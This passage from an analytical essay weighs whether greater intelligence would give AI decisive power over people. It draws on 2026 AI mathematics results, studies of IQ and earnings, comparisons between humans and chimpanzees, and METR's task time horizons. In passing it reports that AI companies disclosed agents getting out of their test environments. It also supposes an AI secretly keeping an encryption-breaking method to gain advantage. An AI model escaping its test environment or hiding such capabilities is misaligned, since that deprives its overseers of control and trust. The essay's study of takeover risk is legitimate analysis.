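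A problem can also be hard for specialists because the technique they need belongs to a distant field, as may have been the case with Sauer's. Society then already has the pieces of a solution, but no one person has them all. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people are bad at combining their intelligence. An AI that has read all the literature does not have this limitation, so it can surpass society without being cleverer than the best specialist in any one field.

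In August, Gowers proposed a rough test: if AI were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, its speed would have produced many more results. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts eight weeks later. Gowers can no longer cite a lack of results as evidence that AI has not overtaken people. However, the manuscripts do not show that AI is now better at every aspect of mathematics, because a system that was better only at finding proofs could also have produced them.

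### A forecast that both sides got wrong

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from both sides published in Asterisk in November 2025, predicted that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would "not be able to independently discover new science".

The second part failed within a year, at least if mathematics counts as science and "independently" allows a person to choose the question. A stricter reader could require the AI to pick its own questions or run its own experiments. That seems too strict for the October results, because a model that is given a problem and produces a new proof has made the discovery itself.

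Both groups erred in the same direction, so neither can count the error in its own favor. It should count somewhat more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the *AI 2027* authors had agreed "only barely" and already considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible, though faster than they expected.

The rest of the forecast has held up so far. People still do most jobs. The forecast also allowed for the possibility that AI might reach expert scores on most tests and still be unable to book a flight reliably. Spectacular proofs in an otherwise familiar world are roughly what one would expect if AI's impact lags as far behind its capability as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

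### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But on November 13, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in the fall of 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

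Patel considers an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but AI companies mostly want cheaper training or smarter models, and they can use a trick without a theory of why it works. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

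The weak point in this argument is that AI research results take more resources to check than proofs do. Lean can check a proof without any experiment, but a company has to train a model with a new method to learn whether the method works, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. AI research therefore falls between mathematics and self-driving cars. Failed experiments seldom hurt anyone, but they take computing power that companies could have used for other experiments.

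Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remained unconvinced that an explosion in AI capability was likely soon. Patel (2026) interviewed him and Kokotajlo on November 27 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could improve its own software fast enough, with fixed computing power and data, to make ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil thought the evidence too weak for much confidence, and gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate their research in 2027.

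Someone who gives a claim a 20 percent probability needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach 50 percent, and someone who starts at 10 percent needs a ratio of 9. Erdil evidently did not consider a year of mathematical breakthroughs to be evidence that strong. This is defensible, because the breakthroughs do not show how far AI research can go without more computing power.

Patel's change of mind was also limited. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reply to critics dated November 24, Patel (2026) still rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. He had concluded from AI's results in mathematics that AI research would speed up, and he expected better models to follow.

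### What the proofs show about power

The proofs are strong evidence that AI could far exceed the best human thinkers outside games. They also show how quickly AI can move past human ability, at least where a computer can check the answer. They are much weaker evidence about how much power that ability would give AI.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results. Leech and colleagues say that even the zeta function result has no practical use, because it only removes randomness from some algorithms that were already fast. Aaronson is sure that some of the new ideas will have practical value once mathematicians understand them. That value would depend on people, although Aaronson notes that they could leave the understanding to AI as well.

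The AI systems gained nothing obvious from their work. The companies got the publicity, and outside mathematicians can build on the public manuscripts. An AI that surpasses every mathematician at proofs therefore does not automatically gain an advantage over mathematicians. It also depends on people for credit. A computer can certify the Riemann proof, but Radar Digital reported that recognition has to come from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

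Some mathematics could confer power more directly. Someone who secretly found a fast way to break common encryption could read other people's messages, and an AI that kept such a method to itself would have an advantage. If Aaronson is right, none of the October results was of this kind, so the proofs provide almost no evidence either way to skeptics who doubt that capability converts into power. Patel's argument gives those skeptics a different reason for concern, because their confidence depends on people having time to limit what AI systems can do, and faster AI research would leave less time.

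## Differences among people, and between people and other animals

People differ in intelligence and also in income, office and influence. Comparing them gives more direct evidence than games and proofs, which show little about how much extra intelligence helps someone in society. Skeptics observe that the cleverest people hold only a small share of the power. Proponents reply that people are too alike in ability for this to be strong evidence, and prefer to compare people with chimpanzees.

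### IQ, income and public office

Chollet argued that if problem-solving depended mainly on the brain, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky quotes Scott Aaronson's answer: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" All three solved problems that no one else had been able to solve, so Chollet was partly wrong. But none of them came close to ruling a country, though Newton ran the Royal Mint and von Neumann sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission.

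Grace makes a similar point about less extraordinary people. She cites an estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130, roughly the top 2 percent, earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ of 100. The estimate comes from Zagorsky's *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007), which used a 2004 survey of 7,403 Americans whom researchers had followed since 1979. According to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, so a 30-point difference gives Grace's range. (The published abstract has $234 as the lower figure.) Zagorsky found no strong link between IQ and wealth. Of people with IQs above 125, 6 percent had maxed out a credit card and 11 percent sometimes missed payments.

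The correlation between IQ and income in these data was 0.30, according to *Smart and rich?*, a textbook illustration from Macmillan. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, so differences in IQ accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in income. Zagorsky's dollar figures could understate the effect of intelligence, because they hold other factors constant and intelligence may have helped people with some of those factors. But the link looks modest elsewhere too. *Educational and economic returns to cognitive ability in low- and middle-income countries*, a review, describes several studies in which people who scored one standard deviation higher (15 points on an IQ scale) earned about 5 to 7 percent more.

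Pay is a poor measure of power, however, and public office is a better one. Grace says that elected representatives are on average only slightly smarter than other people. The Swedish army tested about 90 percent of the men born between 1951 and 1980. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched these tests to records of everyone who had run for the national parliament or a municipal council since 1982. Average ability rose at each step from unsuccessful council candidates to council members, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament were about as able as people in elite professions. Politicians also outscored their own siblings, so a privileged upbringing cannot explain the whole difference.

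Even in these data, ability did not correspond perfectly to power. Dal Bó and colleagues note that Swedes commonly regard mayors as more influential than ordinary members of parliament, but the members of parliament were more able as a group.

The American evidence is cruder. Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018), in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*, estimated how many leaders were in the top 1 percent of ability by counting those who had attended colleges or graduate schools with average test scores at that level. The House of Representatives had the lowest share of any group, at 20.6 percent. Some students at such schools score well below the average, and some get in partly through money or family connections. This probably inflates the figure, but it is unlikely to explain all of the difference between 20.6 percent and the 1 percent in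 the general population.

By the same estimate, about 90 of the roughly 2.5 million American adults in the top 1 percent of ability would have been in the House, or one in 27,000. Someone in this group would be twenty times as likely as the average person to hold a seat, but still almost certain not to hold one. High intelligence seems to be a real advantage in getting power, but these figures don't suggest that it is decisive by itself.

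### The best-paid 1 percent

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the military test scores and later wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Men with higher wages had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115, though it should have kept rising if intelligence brought ever more success. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), ability was also unrelated to differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament. Keuschnigg and colleagues suspected that family background and luck mattered more at the top.

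In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) did not find the Swedish study's plateau in Finland. He used Finnish military test scores and measured earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The two countries' curves looked very similar for the lower 90 percent of earners, but above that point the Swedish curve flattened, while the Finnish one became steeper. In Finland, 29 percent of the best-paid 1 percent had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands, whereas in Sweden the share in the highest band fell steeply among the best-paid 3 percent.

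Terviö considered several explanations, including that rich people may report some earnings as capital income and that some future top earners in Sweden had perhaps not tried hard on the test. He found none fully convincing and called the difference a mystery. He later worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on a larger study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Using data on more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway, they found that the curve was steepest at the top in both countries. The plateau now looks more like a peculiarity of Sweden, or of the Swedish data, than a general fact about success.

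This evidence weakens the skeptics' case less than it might seem to, because top earners are clever as a group but most of them are not geniuses. The best-paid 1 percent in Finland and Norway scored only about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. In Terviö's data, their average score was at the 80th percentile of the men tested.

In any case, a plateau would not show that returns to intelligence diminish. Suppose that every IQ point adds $500 a year to anyone's income, and that one person in a thousand, regardless of IQ, has a lucky break worth $1 million a year. Average IQ would then rise with income but fall back to about 100 among the very richest, even though an extra IQ point would still be worth $500 a year to everyone. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able high earners were, but estimating returns requires measuring how much people at each level of ability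 go on to earn.

Terviö found that average earnings rose with test scores at every level, and somewhat faster near the top. A Swedish analysis described in the review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* found the steepest rise among the lowest scorers and similar slopes for everybody else. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship*, a study of ability and financial well-being, mentions researchers who think some benefits of intelligence level off at an IQ of about 120. The Nordic earnings data give that idea little support. Within the human range, the relationship between test scores and earnings seems roughly linear.

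But the slope of the line depends on the economy. In *Evolving Returns to Personality*, Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024) found that among half a million Finnish men, the labor market rewarded cognitive skills less in 2015 than in 2001, and extraversion more. Proponents can reasonably object that an IQ test covers only part of what they mean by intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that surpasses people at every cognitive talent, "not just the mathy parts", and those talents presumably include much of what makes extraverts valuable to employers.

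### Range restriction

Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most points, because nearly all of them are tall. Height still matters a great deal in basketball, and a very short person would be at a disadvantage. A correlation looks weaker when the sample covers only a narrow part of the variable's range, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Proponents think all data on human intelligence have this problem. Yudkowsky describes humanity as "one tiny little dot in the vastness of mind design space". Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky also argues from genetics that Einstein cannot have had a complex mental faculty that others lack. If such a faculty needed ten gene variants, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That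 is too rare for natural selection to favor the variants for their combined effect. A complex faculty therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and people differ mostly in how well the same machinery works.

A standard formula estimates the correlation R over the full range from the correlation r in a sample:

R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

U is the full spread of ability divided by the spread in the sample, where both spreads are standard deviations.

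The formula comes from fitting a straight line to the data. If ability and income are measured in units that give each a standard deviation of 1 in the sample, the best-fitting line has a slope of r. It accounts for r² of the variance in income, and other causes account for the remaining 1 − r². If the standard deviation of ability were U times as large, the line would account for r²U², and other causes would still contribute 1 − r². R is the square root of the line's share of the new total variance.

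Zagorsky found a correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and income, which means intelligence accounted for 9 percent of the variation in income. If the full spread of ability is three times the human one, the correlation over that full spread, R, is 0.9 / √1.72, or about 0.69, and intelligence would account for 47 percent of the variation.

The calculation holds only if the same straight line continues outside the sample, which is the point in dispute. The line might flatten just beyond the cleverest people, as many skeptics expect, or curve sharply upward, as proponents expect. Data from within the human range fit all three possibilities about equally well.

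The result also depends on U, and nobody knows its value for minds in general. As U grows, R approaches 1 for any positive r, however small. For example, a correlation of 0.05 becomes 0.98 if U is 100. The calculation is therefore not evidence that returns to intelligence are high.

Even if income correlated perfectly with intelligence, it could still rise only slightly with each IQ point, and the correction leaves the slope of the line unchanged. A reader of the political writer Richard Hanania objected to his skepticism by saying that nobody can understand what an AI with an IQ of 1,000 could do. Test makers define IQ by comparison with other people, so a score of 1,000 has no clear meaning. But if Zagorsky's line continued that far, this AI would earn about $180,000 to $550,000 a year more than the average person, as a surgeon might. Proponents who expect intelligence to bring decisive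 power need the curve to bend sharply upward, and they have to find evidence for that outside the human data.

The formula also works only if every mind can be placed on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence and questions it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Hanania quotes, makes a related objection to the idea of speeding up Einstein a thousandfold. Einstein proposed a world government to avoid nuclear war, and Pinker doubts that a machine would deserve to be called superintelligent for making such proposals in seconds instead of years. But if minds do not fall on a single scale, human IQ data are an even worse guide to AI, so this objection weakens the skeptics' evidence as well.

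Range restriction is therefore a good reason to give the human data little weight, but it isn't evidence that returns to intelligence are high. It is also a weaker reason when the AI is only somewhat more capable than the best humans, as in much of Grace's argument, because extrapolating a short way past the data is much safer than extrapolating a long way. Grace guesses that AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann could not take over the world, and that systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. The careers of brilliant people provide some evidence for the first guess but almost none about the second.

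### Chess ratings and the width of the human range

Grace anticipates the objection that people are nearly identical in ability and disputes it with chess ratings. She estimates that about 2,000 points separate the best players from the worst. The gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from the question-and-answer site Chess StackExchange. If the human range is wide compared with the range below it, then people are not nearly identical in ability.

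Her own guesses are too far apart to settle this. The human range is five times as wide as the gap below it if the low guess is right, but only about 70 percent as wide if the high guess is right. The size of that gap also doesn't show how much room there is above people, which is what mainly interests proponents.

In Go, AlphaGo Zero's final rating was about 1,450 points higher than that of the program that beat Lee Sedol, a smaller gap than the 2,000 points Grace gives for the range among people. Ratings in different games are not strictly comparable, and a perfect player might be far above AlphaGo Zero. On the evidence so far, though, people cover a substantial part of the known range of skill at board games, so "tiny little dot" is a poor description of their performance there.

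It is less clearly a poor description of their minds. A world champion has decades more practice than a beginner as well as more talent, so ratings exaggerate the differences in underlying ability. If two people with similar brains can end up 2,000 points apart, the wide range of ratings may mostly reflect training. That would fit Yudkowsky's claim that everyone has the same basic machinery.

Grace adds that programs reached amateur level at chess in the 1950s but did not play at world-champion level until 1997. Forty years seems a long time to cross a human range that is supposed to be tiny. However, the time depends heavily on the method, so the history of chess programs is better evidence about the pace of research than about how much people differ. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beyond the best humans in about a day and a half. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable addition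 in 2023 to helping Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Grace's argument shows that people can differ enormously in ability, which makes the human data somewhat more informative than proponents usually allow. But it can't justify giving the data full weight. There is no rating scale for dealing with governments or running companies, so nobody can say how much of the possible range people cover at the tasks that would matter most.

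### People and chimpanzees

Proponents point to the much wider gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky asks why the fact that the smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets doesn't prove that no human can walk on the Moon. This is a good reply to anyone who infers the limits of intelligence from what the cleverest members of one species can do. But he also treats the comparison as positive evidence that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in power, even between species that share about 95 percent of their genetic material.

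People have far more power than other animals. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, is skeptical about the value of general intelligence but presents the case for it fairly. The human population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion, and people have settled every continent. The survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on what people decide to do with the forests where chimpanzees live.

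Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of the brain. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest, as Klotz notes. Natural selection nevertheless kept enlarging the brain for several million years. Yudkowsky infers that additional brain tissue became more valuable over that period, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. If he is right, returns to intelligence were rising as our ancestors evolved into modern humans.

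However, natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and those traits don't necessarily give a species power over others. Larger brains may also have become more valuable because there was more to learn from other people. A good memory is more useful to a child whose group can make fire, spears and boats than to one whose group can't.

Skeptics discount the comparison between people and other animals mainly because it is a single case, and intelligence was not the only thing that changed. People also have language, skilled hands, long childhoods and large cooperative groups, and above all they pass on what they learn. Only one lineage has combined all these traits, and there is no equally clever lineage without shared knowledge to compare it with.

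Experiments with young children can separate some of the causes. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests involved physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities or using a stick to reach something. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of these right, and the orangutans 59 percent. Other tests involved social skills, such as copying a solution or working out where someone was looking. The children got about 74 percent of these right, and the apes about a third.

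At this age, children were no better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects but much better at learning from others, as we would expect if people owe their success to a talent for acquiring culture. But the experiment has weaknesses. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children on the social tests. The apes were mostly older, and many were adults, whereas the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Adult humans would have done far better than any chimpanzee on the physical tests, but they have also had years of teaching, so comparing adults would bring back the confounding.

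Individual brainpower also does not easily explain the timing of human success. According to Klotz, *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and took about 290,000 of them to develop agriculture. Nuclear weapons followed within another 10,000 years. If people had roughly the same inborn abilities throughout, their power grew enormously while their individual intelligence hardly changed.

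Proponents answer that chimpanzees have been around for at least as long as humans and have not developed agriculture, so human intelligence was necessary even if agriculture took a long time to follow. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, as Yudkowsky imagines, could also do 10,000 years of thinking in less than four days. Pinker objects that science depends on experiments as well as thought, and that laboratories and clinical trials would still run at their usual speed. The long delay before agriculture is therefore good evidence that human brains were not enough by themselves, but not that a much faster mind would have to wait as long.

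### Grace's stone-age genius

Grace illustrates the importance of culture with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average 21st-century American, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's far greater power comes from other people's accumulated discoveries and from institutions that let millions of strangers cooperate. Grace concludes that an AI with merely human intelligence and no access to society would achieve almost nothing. She writes that human-level intelligence without culture achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

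The example is persuasive about human-level intelligence, but it does not compare intelligence and culture fairly. Alice and Bob differ in culture by many thousands of years of accumulated discoveries, but in intelligence only by the gap between a genius and an average person. Culture was bound to look more important because it varies over nearly its whole historical range, while intelligence varies over a small part of what may be possible. This range restriction also weakens the income data.

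A chimpanzee in modern New York, a useful third case, would be surrounded by the same shops, banks and telephones as Bob but could use almost none of them. So culture without enough intelligence helps about as little as intelligence without culture. Human success seems to depend on something like the product of the two, so it makes little sense to ask which one is responsible for all of it.

It is less clear whether more intelligence would multiply the value of culture again. Grace thinks that a modern genius lives much like anyone else, and that a person twice as clever as everyone else could buy a larger share of existing technology but would not have technology twice as good. Humans may have differed from chimpanzees by crossing a threshold at which knowledge began to accumulate from one generation to the next. Crossing it would have brought an enormous gain that further intelligence would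 not necessarily repeat. Grace also notes that the small differences between human and ape brains may mainly concern communication. Language models learned to use human language years ago, so they cannot gain from learning it again.

### Elephants, gnats and horseshoe crabs

Grace points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, and have no obviously greater control over the environment. Klotz extends the argument to the fossil record. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years with little change, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 percent of all species, and the animals that survived tended to be small, able to burrow or able to eat a wide range of foods. Paleontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with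 larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young and raise them more slowly.

A species can survive for a long time without having much power over what happens to it. Horseshoe crabs have outlasted the dinosaurs, but drug companies now collect hundreds of thousands of them a year for their blood, and the crabs can do nothing about it. Proponents of AI risk worry that AI could put humans in a similar position, and they would take little comfort in the species surviving.

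Elephants and gnats are better evidence, because Grace's claim about them concerns control. But elephants and gnats mostly do not compete for the same things, so an elephant would have little reason to dominate gnats even if it could. The comparison does show that a more intelligent species does not always gain control over a less intelligent one. Across the animal kingdom, control seems to rise very little with intelligence until one reaches people, and then it rises enormously.

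This pattern matters for the argument about range restriction because the animal kingdom covers the widest range of intelligence ever observed. If control barely rises over most of that range and then rises sharply, the standard correction should not be used, because it assumes a straight-line relation. Proponents can take some encouragement from the upward bend, since their argument needs one. But the curve bends only once, where culture began to accumulate, and this cannot show whether it bends again above the human level.

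### AI inherits human culture too

Even if culture explains human success, current AI systems do not need to spend thousands of years building a culture of their own, because their developers train them on a large part of what people have written. Grace accepts this, and her best guess is that AI systems will easily outdo people at extracting information from humanity's records and at coordinating with one another, so the cultural explanation probably leaves them "at least as likely to outperform humans".

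AI may be better suited to accumulating knowledge than people are. Yudkowsky observes that every newborn human has to start from scratch, whereas software can copy what it has learned. A person needs twenty years or more to reach the frontier of a single field, but developers could in principle give what one AI system has learned to a million copies. The cultural explanation, first used to discount the chimpanzee comparison, therefore also gives proponents a new argument.

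AI can inherit only so much in this way. Grace notes that people also learn by copying habits, by working alongside others and by using equipment that embodies knowledge nobody wrote down. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the factory's engineering without understanding all of it. AI systems could acquire some of this knowledge too, but only if people give them similar opportunities.

A more important difference from the chimpanzee case is that people can use what AI systems discover. Chimpanzees gained nothing from human inventions because they could not understand or operate them. But a person can take a drug or run a program that an AI created without being able to create it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human ability depends more on tools than on biology. As long as people own the systems and share in what they produce, more machine discoveries make people more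 powerful too. The chimpanzee comparison fits much better if AI systems can build up knowledge that they do not share with people.

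## Current AI systems and the objection that they are not yet agents

People already use AI systems in offices, hospitals and government departments, so they can see directly how much these systems have changed the world. Skeptics think the effects are small for systems that can prove famous conjectures, and take this as a sign that capability does not easily turn into power. Proponents answer that their argument is about agents that plan, adapt and act alone, whereas people mostly use today's systems as tools.

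### A quarter of American workplaces

According to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25.0 percent of US business establishments use AI, and 28.2 percent expect to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Current use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

The Census Bureau asks whether a business uses AI in any of its functions. Occasional use by a few employees could therefore count, and the figures are weak evidence about hours or profits. Adoption also depends on workplace size. Most workplaces with more than 250 staff expect to be using AI in six months, while adoption among those with fewer than 10 is rising more slowly than before. Lichtenberg thinks AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution.

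The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that this count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink when people leave. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. Lichtenberg reports that the bank still expects larger cuts and describes the layoff wave as delayed.

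Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centers employs 319,000 more people than its normal trend would predict. AI's largest measurable effect on employment so far therefore comes from data center construction. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. This is a very large effect on the world, but it mostly reflects what investors expect AI to do later.

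### From thermostats to mining empires

What proponents mean by an agent determines how much of this evidence they can set aside. In her 2022 essay, Grace describes a scale that starts with a thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and then one that also operates the windows. The scale ends with a utility maximizer, which always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences, given what it believes. To keep a room at 68 degrees, such a system might upgrade the house, pay for research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire.

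Nothing physical can reach the far end of the scale, because the calculations would be intractable. Grace suspects that people are not very far along it, though far enough to be alarming. She also describes systems that reliably help to bring about a goal without looking for new ways to do it, such as a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. The robot would have no tendency to improve itself or to acquire a second house. Grace guessed that the AI systems of 2022 were more like this robot than like a maximizer, but added that "present systems aren't the concern". She therefore discounted the evidence from current systems, even though she doubts much of the argument for AI risk.

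Grace warns that a single scale may hide important differences, and at least two properties matter here. One is competence at long tasks, the ability to carry a project through many steps without help. The other is drive, a readiness to use any effective means, including means that nobody assigned. A builder who can put up a house unsupervised, then goes home when the contract ends, is very competent at long tasks but has little drive. A coding agent could likewise finish a month's work alone without doing anything outside the project.

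If proponents discount evidence from current AI systems because the systems lack competence at long tasks, researchers can measure how quickly that is changing and estimate when the objection will stop applying. If proponents mean that the systems lack drive, the objection will still apply even after the systems succeed at long tasks. There is already some sign that AI agents pursue goals by means nobody assigned them, since AI companies have disclosed cases in which agents got out of their test environments.

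Grace doubts that there will be much economic demand for strongly goal-directed AI. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways, and a system that pursued its goal too zealously would cause its owner trouble. If she is right, AI systems could become extremely competent without becoming strongly goal-directed. Proponents could still say that the agents they worry about had not arrived, but the lack of demand for such agents would also make the future they fear less likely.

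Grace also questions how much an agent gains over a person who uses equally capable AI as a tool. An agent can take the final goal into account at every step, and it needs no interface between person and tool. But she expects the lack of an interface to matter mainly in brief, fast tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but has little advantage in choosing a mortgage, because anyone can fetch a calculator for that. The odds-chess results fit this, because Leela's handicap could be much larger when its opponents had to move quickly. If so, agency would matter most in a conflict too fast for people to consult their own AI systems.

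### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measure of competence at long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

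p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and b is how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The probability is 80 percent when (t/h)^b equals 1/4, so if b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. A smaller b makes that fraction smaller.

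A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI system can do, though people often take it for the length of time the system can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time at another third.

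The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would reach a working month (170 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) around October 2028. Proponents cannot easily reject the measure if the trend fails, because the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

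The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the people METR timed were systematically slow or fast, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The November figure could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Known biases also have opposite effects. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, whereas METR (2026) estimated in March that noise in the task lengths might have inflated the best models' horizons enough to justify lowering them by about 30 percent.

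*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows that the numbers are hard to interpret even for someone who works at METR. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, that looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The November result is close to the January forecast, but the comparison is only rough because the tasks changed.

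### Work without a clear score

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a program can usually score them, while ordinary work involves other people, unwritten background and results that a program can't grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR compares its human testers to new hires or outside contractors, because someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

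AI companies can train models most easily where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not be general. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

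AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment closer to a real research project. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues gave leading AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, often because of poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. Each agent stopped with more than half of its budget for AI services unspent, although the instructions encouraged it to spend the money.

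Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate, and want to include opponents in future tests. Still, the failures are relevant to why skeptics discount proponents' evidence, because an agent that gives up on its best idea on the first day and cannot budget its resources would make a poor strategist, even if it writes code well.

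AI companies' internal data show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons, which are based on models' scores on a general index of capability. For September, the estimated horizon at 80 percent reliability was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents were 80 percent reliable only on jobs that would take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's only on jobs that would take about 9 minutes.

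OpenAI's agents nevertheless completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Both figures fit METR's formula if b is about 0.6, meaning that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Agents fail at a fair number of short tasks yet finish many long ones, so they are useful to someone who checks the results but hard to trust alone. Their success also depends on the type of work, as they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for running models.

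Naam's comparison probably exaggerates agents' weakness somewhat. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and staff may give agents the jobs they find most awkward. But even if the true gap is a tenth as large, a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks greatly overstates what agents can do unaided in an ordinary office. Proponents who say current systems are not yet full agents have good evidence.

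### Deployment and diffusion

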